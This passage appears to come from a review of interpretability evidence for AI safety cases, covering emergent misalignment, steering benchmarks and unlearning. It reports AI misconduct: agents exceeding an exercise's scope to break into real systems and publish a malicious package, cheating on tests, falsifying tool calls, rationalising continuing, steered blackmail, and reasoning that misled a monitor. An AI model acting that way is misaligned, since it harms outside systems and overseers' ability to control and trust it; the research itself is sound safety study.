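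Suppose a model often gives reckless financial advice, and a feature for gambling is more active in its reckless answers than in its sensible ones. The feature correlates with the behaviour, but it might be active only because the answers mention betting. If suppressing the feature makes the advice sensible, the feature is a cause of the behaviour inside the model. The cause in the training data might be a batch of jokes mislabelled as serious advice. To confirm this, the developer would have to retrain the model without the batch and see whether the behaviour disappears.

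Steering experiments can mislead in two ways. Adding a vector can force a behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses by itself, so suppressing the vector in a model that already misbehaves is more informative. But suppression can also work by disrupting the model in general, which is why the experiments on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 included random features as controls. Retraining avoids both problems, but it is so expensive for a large model that researchers often settle for finding training data that fit their hypothesis.

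### Persona features in GPT-4o

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This spread from narrow bad training to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues investigated its cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of question had no such effect.

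They measured misalignment as the share of answers to 44 test questions that a language model judged malicious, illegal or unethical. To find the internal cause, they compared the models before and after fine-tuning:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base GPT-4o, the version that had only learned to predict text.
2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions, and compute for each feature i the difference Δ_i = (average activation after fine-tuning) − (average activation before).
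3. Take the 1,000 features that increased most, and steer the original GPT-4o with each of them at the same strength.
4. For the 40 that caused the most misbehaviour, find the greatest strength that leaves at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent, and keep the ten features with the strongest effect.
5. Steer the misaligned models away from each of the ten.

Adding any of the ten features made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues labelled the strongest feature "toxic persona". Most of the others concerned sarcasm, satire or fiction.

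The toxic persona feature ranked only tenth by increase in activation. None of the nine features above it was among the ten that best controlled the behaviour, so the largest change inside the model was a poor guide to the cause. The researchers also ranked the features using only examples from the fine-tuning data, as an auditor without the test questions would have to do:

| Feature | Rank on the test questions | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
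|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The four most important features stayed in the top 100, so an auditor could have found them without knowing about the misbehaviour. The auditor would still have needed test questions to learn which of the 100 mattered.

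No single feature explains the whole behaviour. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm and satire feature did cause factual errors. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways, and no model's misbehaviour matched the effect of steering with any one feature.

Another experiment suggests why bad advice strengthens the toxic persona feature. Steering the original model with this feature lowered the loss on every set of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. A model learning to imitate bad advice therefore lowers its loss by becoming more like the toxic character, which also does many things the training examples never showed.

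Wang and colleagues had written the data, so they already knew which part of it was the cause and could vary the share of bad examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The toxic persona feature's activation rose noticeably at only 5 per cent, when the test questions still showed no misalignment.

The feature also helped distinguish two effects that look alike in a model's answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary answers written by people sometimes raised its misalignment score too, but the feature barely rose, and the bad answers came with general incoherence. The researchers concluded that this was probably a different problem.

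Corrective training removed most of the misalignment quickly. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, which came from one ambiguous answer. Training it instead on 120 correct health answers reduced the score to 0.5 per cent. The 120 examples took 35 training steps, but on a wider set of tests some misbehaviour had not returned to its original level after 180 steps. The model corrected with health answers also wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. The corrective training did not require knowledge of the feature, although the feature's activation fell as the model improved.

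The conditions favoured the investigation because the misbehaviour was already known and easy to trigger, and the fine-tuning was brief and covered a narrow subject. Wang and colleagues say that investigating the effects of longer and broader training might require other tools.

### Evidence for a feature's label

A steering experiment can show that a feature affects behaviour even if the feature's name is wrong. Wang and colleagues supported the name "toxic persona" with several observations. In web text, the feature responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it responded most to jailbreaks and to passages that users had marked as offensive. Answers steered with the feature sounded like a comically evil character, and the logit lens linked it to words about killing and attacks.

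All of that would also fit a feature that represents toxic language rather than a persona. The best evidence for a persona comes from comparing jailbreaks that ask the model to become a character without rules with jailbreaks that use other methods. The feature's highest activation in a prompt separated the persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. If persona jailbreaks also contain more offensive language, that could explain part of their separation from other jailbreaks.

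The ten features may describe the misalignment as much as cause it, because the researchers searched models that were already misaligned and kept the features with the strongest effect on the test questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this problem by extracting a persona representation before any misaligned model exists. It also compares each intervention with a random one of the same size.

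*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different change, in which a model loses some of its ability to keep characters distinct and stable. The paper proposes adding an objective to preserve this ability during the harmful fine-tuning, then checking whether the assistant still shifts towards harmful characters. If it did, losing the ability would not be necessary for the effect. The result would matter to developers because a damaged ability and an unwanted character need different remedies.

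The label has held up well on other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning and found that features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation had increased. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in normal models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text linked to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Such stories are therefore a plausible origin for the persona, but showing that they produced it would require training a model without them.

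### Russian answers to English questions

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English, though nobody had deliberately introduced this behaviour. During a pre-release audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to read the model's activations. Its descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as someone whose first language was not English.

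In one transcript, the word "vodka" in the prompt does not seem to explain why the model answered in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five transcripts, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the answer's language long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

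The readings often came before any plausible cue, so the researchers suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data. Someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from faint hints. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

The discovery does not depend on the NLA, so it is stronger evidence than another NLA reading would be, but it does not confirm every part of the account. The NLA may have misreported a plan to answer in Russian as a belief about the user, and replacing one word in the prompt does not show which it was. The case also rests on the timing of the readings and the matching data, not on experiments that suppress the representation or retrain the model without the faulty pairs.

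### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can also start with a concept and ask which behaviours it influences. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral text, because these sometimes influenced the results.

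The researchers checked the vectors' labels on text that did not name the emotions. The vector for "sad" was active on a prompt about a dead dog, and "afraid" on one about a break-in. In other prompts they changed only a number, such as the dose of a painkiller, and the activations changed with the seriousness of the situation. A vector that responded only to certain words would not have changed in this way.

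The main causal test measured the model's stated preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, and rated each activity using Elo, the chess rating system. They then steered the model with an emotion vector while it read half of the activities. On average, the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that would otherwise win half its comparisons would win about 77 per cent after the increase and 15 per cent after the decrease.

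Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with how closely its activation had tracked the model's preferences beforehand. Steering that only disrupted the model in general would not produce this pattern, so the result is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's preferences as well as correlating with them.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that strengthening the "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on tasks, while strengthening "calm" made both less likely. They stress that these results don't imply that the model feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, connects such behaviour with training that makes models act like a character with human traits.

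The study gives a broader account of the cause in training than the language-switching case does. The base model had similar emotion activations before assistant training, which suggests they come mainly from human writing. Assistant training made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "spiteful" less active, by similar amounts on neutral and upsetting prompts. The comparison does not show which training examples caused the shift or how much the shift changed the rate of blackmail.

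### Evidence in the incident inquiries of 2026

Two inquiries in 2026 tried to explain serious, unplanned misconduct. In one, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

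The company first reported that Claude believed the environment was simulated, but later said that it should not have made so strong a claim from the model's statements alone. It then examined the model's internals with NLAs and the template lens, a tool that measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control. Of 234 actions that the model described as simulated, 44 (19 per cent) had NLA descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. This figure would be more informative if compared with the rate in an exercise that really was simulated.

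NLAs also suggested rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model told investigators that its actions were harmless. Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may simply have described that text. The evidence was slightly stronger for an unreleased research model in the same inquiry. In 10 of the 210 answers where that model justified continuing, there was a stable signal of rationalisation, and there was none in the answers where it chose to stop.

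The company called the evidence from Mythos 5's internals weakly suggestive and inconclusive on its own. It put most trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, which researchers have more experience interpreting. Much of its causal evidence came from black-box experiments, in which investigators edited the transcript and let the model continue. At one point, clearer signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model kept acting outside the exercise about as often. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped it in 90 per cent of runs when placed immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when placed three turns earlier. The investigators suspected that the model's own recent activity was making it continue.

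Anthropic also searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Such reasoning occurred in training but did not become more common as training went on. The best evidence came from two versions of Mythos 5 trained from the same intermediate point. The version with more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits had an average bias score of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This shows that the training mix affected the behaviour, but not what originally produced the bias. The company now considers it a mistake to have left out early versions of such exercises.

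The other inquiry concerned OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July while taking a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew mainly on a copy of the message board the agents had set up without permission, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. Neither source included activations. The three investigators also spoke with nine researchers.

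METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. The agents had discussed these aims at length with one another, which gave the investigators direct evidence that is missing when a model acts alone. However, about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, though only in small tests. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and these made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents under investigation. The inquiry did not cover how training had shaped the behaviour.

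### Whether outputs or training data would have been enough

When researchers in OpenAI's study rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing, for wrong answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Anyone reading that reasoning could have formed the persona hypothesis without an SAE. Another group, working with smaller models, found a vector with similar effects by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. The SAE's advantage was that it quickly supplied readable candidate causes.

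The rise of the toxic persona feature at 5 per cent bad data is the clearest case of a warning in a model's internals that behavioural tests missed. But a developer could also inspect the data. A random sample of 100 examples from such a set would contain at least one bad example more than 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), although a reviewer might not recognise subtly wrong health advice. In the language case, a program that compared the languages of each prompt and answer would have found the faulty pairs. The NLA suggested what to look for, but an auditor who saw an English question with a Russian answer might have thought of it too.

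A model's written reasoning can also hide the cause of its behaviour. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. With the written reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent, because the reasoning's claims about a simulation had led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless.

### Verdict

The grade for identifying an internal cause of a recurring behaviour is "met in a test setting". Steering with persona features produced and suppressed misalignment in GPT-4o, and the researchers knew what had caused the misalignment because they had written the training data. The exact meaning of the features is still disputed.

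The goal of tracing an accidental behaviour to its cause is "partly met". In Claude Opus 4.6, NLA readings led researchers to faulty training data that fit the behaviour, but they did not retrain the model, so the confirmation is indirect. In the cybersecurity incidents, the internal evidence was weak and a search of the training found no single cause.

These studies don't measure how much access to a model's internals adds, because none of them gave one team the internals and another only the outputs and training data. The persona feature gave an earlier warning than OpenAI's behavioural test, but in Anthropic's incident inquiry, investigators learned more from edited transcripts than from the internals.

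## Changing a behaviour by editing internals

Researchers who have traced a behaviour to an internal cause can try to remove or correct it by editing the activations or weights responsible. They aim for an edit that works reliably and leaves the model's other abilities intact.

A small causal test only requires an edit to have some predicted effect. In the Dallas experiment, the swapped features had to make Claude 3.5 Haiku say "Sacramento" on one prompt, and the researchers didn't need to know how the same swap would affect unrelated prompts. The OpenAI team that steered GPT-4o with persona features accepted strengths at which up to 10 per cent of answers were incoherent, which is reasonable when looking for causes but not in a released model. A correction has to work on every prompt that could trigger the behaviour, and someone has to measure the damage it does to unrelated tasks.

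Most published measurements concern SAEs, because a feature with a readable label looks like a dial for a single concept. Researchers turn the dial in two ways. They can add the feature's direction v to the activation x, scaled by a steering factor α and the feature's highest observed value m:

x′ = x + α m v

Or they can clamp the feature, which means replacing its current value a with a chosen value c:

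x′ = x + (c − a) v

Clamping a feature leaves every other feature and the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. Setting the clamped value c to zero only removes the feature's contribution, while a negative c pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these edits with ordinary ways of controlling a model. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and tested how well each method could work a concept into the model's answers to everyday instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. Methods that needed training data received 144 examples per concept, half of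 which expressed it.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting: a language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT: fine-tuning that learns an edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA: fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: one direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
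| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 |

Prompting scored higher than the SAE feature on about 94 per cent of the concepts, counting ties as half. The linear probe was among the best detectors of the same concepts (AUROC 0.94), but its direction was one of the worst for steering. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept gave slightly worse steering than choosing the feature with the matching label.

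The labels account for part of the SAEs' low score, because they were generated automatically and often name particular words instead of more abstract ideas. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues drew the concepts from the SAEs' own feature lists, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. A developer with a specific problem may not have a matching feature. *AxBench* also tests whether methods can add a harmless topic, not whether they can remove a harmful habit, and its instructions come from cooperative users. Jailbreaks can defeat a prompt, and an internal edit might resist them better, but the benchmark did not test this.

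### Strength, effect and fluency

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) illustrates the main trade-off by steering a Gemma model with a feature for hair as it continues the words "She saw". With weak steering, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes and did not mention hair. At the best strength, it wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". With strong steering, it repeated the word "hair" to the end of the text.

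Hypothetical ratings show how the *AxBench* score would treat such a sequence if the instruction were to describe a person:

| Steering | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5 |
| Strong | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2 |
| Extreme | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best overall score comes at moderate steering strength, where the effect is only partial. A partial effect is acceptable for making a model mention hair, but if the aim is to stop it from sabotaging code, some sabotage continues, and the developer can reduce it further only by damaging other answers. Wu and colleagues found that every increase in strength lowered the instruction-following score, whichever steering method they used. They also used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths for each concept, and a developer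 correcting a rare behaviour may have too few examples to do that.

### Better ways to choose a feature

Arad and colleagues argue that many SAE features steer badly because they only detect patterns in the input. When strongly amplified, a feature that responds to the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". They devised an output score for each feature. To compute it, they use the logit lens to find the 20 tokens the feature most promotes, amplify the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), and measure how much the top one of those tokens gains in rank and probability. This requires one run of the model per feature and no labelled data.

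On Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average *AxBench* score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA had scored about 0.6 at both layers, and prompting had scored about 1.07. At layer 31, the selected features did better than any other method that edits activations along a single direction, including ReFT-r1, which needs labelled examples of each concept.

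Two things make the improvement look larger than it is. The selected average covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the rival methods' averages cover all concepts. Arad and colleagues' unselected features also already scored well above the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for the same layers, possibly because the two groups sampled different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. This discrepancy accounts for most of the apparent gain over the original result at layer 31.

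Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They labelled features with the tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, so a feature often active in posts tagged "baseball" received that label. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the relabelled features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting also did better on the new labels, probably because the labels are simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on the new labels, where it might also have improved. They conclude that SAEs are better at steering than the *AxBench* results suggested, but they still found prompting stronger. They describe feature steering as controlled damage that is less useful in production than in research.

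Other work tries to predict which features will steer. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that the number and closeness of similar directions in the SAE's dictionary partly predict how hard a researcher must push a feature, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.82. The prediction was weaker in late layers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour in the data are not the best set for steering it, and proposes adding closely related features.

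The preliminary note *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a feature feeds into. Two features responded to the word "green", and both were active when a Claude model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second feature connected to later features for the hexadecimal colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing that feature made the model give the code for blue.

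They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, of which only one in each group changed the model's answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 means always ranking the right feature first and 0.5 is chance, Opus scored 0.446 from the usual descriptions, barely better than guessing, and 0.355 when it also saw the downstream connections. In a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail, only one of several "desperation" features led to blackmail when strengthened, the one whose connections concerned acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

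### Whether readable features steer better

If interpretability automatically brought control, SAEs with clearer features should also steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs of five designs and six levels of sparsity, trained on three open models. They measured interpretability by how accurately a language model could pick out the texts that activate a feature from the feature's description, and steering with the *AxBench* procedure.

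The study compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which measures how often, across all pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better. It runs from −1 (never) through 0 (half the time) to 1 (always). The result was 0.298, so the rankings agreed on roughly 65 per cent of pairs. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared for those with hundreds of features active at once.

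Wang, Hu and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. If amplifying a feature raises the top token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the measure, which is the negative log of that probability, falls from −ln 0.2 = 1.61 to −ln 0.6 = 0.51, a large shift. This selection roughly doubled the steering scores on all three models, from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40. The researchers describe this as a 52.52 per cent improvement over the output score of Arad and colleagues, but that number is the difference between two percentage gains over unselected features. Compared directly, the new scores are 13 to 41 per cent higher than the output score's. Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best, which may inflate the result.

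Among the selected features, τ fell to 0.082, which is indistinguishable from zero. Choosing an SAE because its features are easy to describe therefore gives a developer little assurance that it will be useful for correcting a model's behaviour.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Removing knowledge, which researchers call unlearning, is closer to what a safety case needs than adding a topic. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge from two Gemma models with about two billion weights each. They started with a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions and kept only those that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, to rule out lucky guesses. This left 172 questions for the older model.

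One feature responded to text about mutation and selective pressure. The researchers clamped it to a fixed value whenever it was active and tested the model on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. This probability began to fall at clamping values between −10 and −15. By about −20 the model was equally certain of a wrong answer, while its loss on general web text had hardly risen. More negative values did not change the answer further but multiplied the added loss, though it stayed low in absolute terms. Accuracy on unrelated questions held until at least −30. For this question, a range of values therefore changed the answer with little other damage. The edit changed the answer in 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices, and for other features and questions the number varied from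 2 to 24.

To remove more of the knowledge, Farrell and colleagues clamped 10 to 50 features at once, choosing ones that were often active on hazardous biology and rarely on Wikipedia text. They compared this method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model so that hazardous text disrupts its activations but ordinary text does not. Both methods removed similar amounts of the knowledge. The SAE edits caused more errors than RMU did on unrelated questions about history, geography and computer science, but increased loss on web text less.

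In a further check, the researchers used the chosen features only to detect biology, then pushed the activation in random directions. The older model unlearned just as well, so the original edit may only have confused it whenever biology came up. Random directions worked much worse in the newer model. The knowledge remained in both models' weights, so the method could protect only a model that people reach through a company's servers. Later papers, including *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), have continued this work, so the 2024 comparison with RMU may be out of date.

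### SAEBench and its audit

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned the unlearning experiment into a standard test, one of eight run on more than 200 SAEs. The test tries 16 combinations of settings, discards any that bring accuracy on unrelated questions to 99 per cent or below, and bases the unlearning score on the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology among the rest. At the latest layers tested in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SAEs of every size scored close to zero for unlearning, although Arad and colleagues had found the best features for steering in late layers. An SAE that can make a model talk about a subject may therefore be no use for making it forget that subject.

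Another test checks whether an edit changes one fact and leaves related facts unchanged, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. A method trained with labelled examples scored 0.87 out of 1. A widely used SAE scored 0.71 on the same test in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). Karvonen, Rager and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks. But Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and others in which no rival method gave more control than SAEs for the same loss of ability. That experiment tried to stop models from writing regular expressions (a notation for text searches) in code.

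Chanin, who co-wrote *SAEBench*, found two of its editing tests unfit for use. One deletes the features most tied to gender from a classifier that has learned to confuse gender with profession. The other checks whether deleting the features for one category harms only that category. When either test deleted 500 features, a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) score fell as its training progressed, so researchers who chose SAEs by these scores could have picked worse ones. Chanin did not audit the benchmark's unlearning test.

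### Steering towards honesty

Checks of fluency and general knowledge cannot catch every side effect. Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty with a direction made by subtracting activations on dishonest answers from activations on honest ones, and the models made false confessions. The steering may have made them readier to confess without making them more truthful. The researchers noticed the problem only because they knew which behaviour each model had learned. Anthropic had a similar doubt when it suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, since it could not rule out that the vectors also represented ethical restraint.

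### Verdict

The grade for correcting a behaviour is "partly met". Edits to SAE features changed the answers of small open models and removed some hazardous knowledge, sometimes with only small side effects, but no published test shows an edit that reliably removes a behaviour and leaves everything else intact. A safety case could cite such an edit, with its measured side effects, as evidence that it weakened a behaviour on the prompts tested, but not as evidence that the model has lost the ability.

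Prompting inserts concepts better than SAE steering does, scoring 0.894 against 0.165 in *AxBench*. Better feature selection and labels have narrowed the gap but did not close it. For unlearning, the SAE edits of 2024 had no clear advantage over fine-tuning. These comparisons did not test whether internal edits hold up better than prompts when users try to defeat them.

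## Predicting behaviour on inputs nobody has tested

The experiments on explaining and editing models measured effects on inputs that researchers had chosen. A safety case must also cover the inputs a model receives in use, which researchers don't choose. The goal is to predict, from a model's internals, what it will do on inputs unlike those already examined. To add value, the prediction must also be more accurate than one based on the model's outputs alone.

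### How far a new input is from the tests

Suppose a bank draws 10,000 English questions at random from its customers' messages, and its AI assistant handles every one properly. If the assistant failed on more than 0.03 per cent of such questions, a run of 10,000 without a failure would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Predicting that it will properly handle the next question from the same customers is interpolation, and the test results already support it.

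The calculation is valid only if new questions come from the same source as the old ones, so it no longer applies after a shift in inputs, such as customers starting to write in Tagalog or paste in long contracts. A shift in situation is harder to deal with. If the bank let the assistant move money and stopped reviewing its work, the messages could look the same as before, but a model that had behaved well because it expected a review might act differently. The bank can test Tagalog questions once somebody thinks of them, but it can't safely test what the assistant does with unsupervised access to real accounts.

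### Whether one answer will be correct

In the most direct test of such forecasts, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model's answer to a particular question was correct. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model, and used five tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had at least partly identified. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two bounds. According to the earlier research, it checks each bound separately and says yes only if both checks succeed.

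The researchers first found where the model stores such an intermediate result. They trained a set of directions until swapping the activation along those directions between two prompts changed the answer as the account implied. Their main forecasting method, counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

1. Collect questions of the familiar type that the model answered correctly.
2. Run the model on a new question and record its answer, along with the part of the activation that holds the intermediate result.
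3. Insert that part into the model's runs on several of the familiar questions, leaving everything else unchanged.
4. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the inserted result implies.

If the implied answer appears in 18 of 20 runs, for example, the score is 0.9, and the method predicts that the answer to the new question is probably correct, because a properly computed intermediate result should also work in other contexts. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new question.

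To create unfamiliar inputs, the researchers changed details that should not matter to the task and kept the changes that lowered the model's accuracy. They compared their method with the model's confidence (the probability it gave its answer) and with a linear probe trained on the last token of the prompt. Half of the test answers were correct. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the ten tests, using the best version of the confidence score.

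| Task and change | Model's confidence | Linear probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two bounds, different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name of the person who receives an object, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city, prompt in Japanese | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Country of a city, all examples from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
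| Instruction not to discuss Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Instruction not to discuss Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests, and its average AUROC was 13.84 per cent higher than earlier methods'. The probe scored 0.955 on ordinary price questions, ahead of the simulation's 0.907, but fell to 0.63 when the currency sign changed, so testing on familiar data is not enough to predict behaviour on new inputs.

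This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help after a shift in inputs. However, the method has to run the model on a new question before making a prediction, so it can check a live answer but can't tell a developer beforehand which kinds of question the model will get wrong. It also needs a mechanism that somebody has already worked out. For the multiple-choice exam, the researchers knew only how the model handles the format of the options. On familiar questions, the model's confidence predicted correctness slightly better than the simulation did.

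*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) sets a harder task for a public competition. Entrants must predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve most variants of it. Mathematicians wrote the steps of each solution as a short program, so the organisers can change the numbers in a problem and compute the new answer. This comes closer to the goal because entrants predict behaviour on inputs the model has not yet received.

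The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion weights. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58 per cent of the time (±7.5 percentage points), barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A classifier based on confidence signals during the model's reasoning was right 69 per cent of the time (±10 points). Both methods are starting points for entrants to improve on, so these results don't show how well the best methods could do.

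### Which rule a model has learned

A developer would learn more from knowing the rule a model applies to a whole class of inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to accept or reject strings of parentheses. They built the training data so that two rules always gave the same answer. A model could check whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal, or whether the parentheses were properly nested. The rules disagree only on strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, which the models never saw in training. Some models applied neither rule to these strings and looked only at the first symbol.

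| String | Seen in training? | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Type seen | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| (()( | Type seen | Reject | Reject | Accept |
|)( | Type not seen | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| )(() | Type not seen | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Every model was at least 99 per cent accurate on strings of the familiar type, so its answers there could not show which rule it had learned. Li and colleagues instead examined the attention weights, which set how much each attention head reads from each earlier position. In some heads, the weights at the end of a string separated the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from all the others. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the relevant strings.

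Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings mostly followed the nesting rule on new ones. But only 68 per cent of the models that mostly followed the rule on new strings had such a head.

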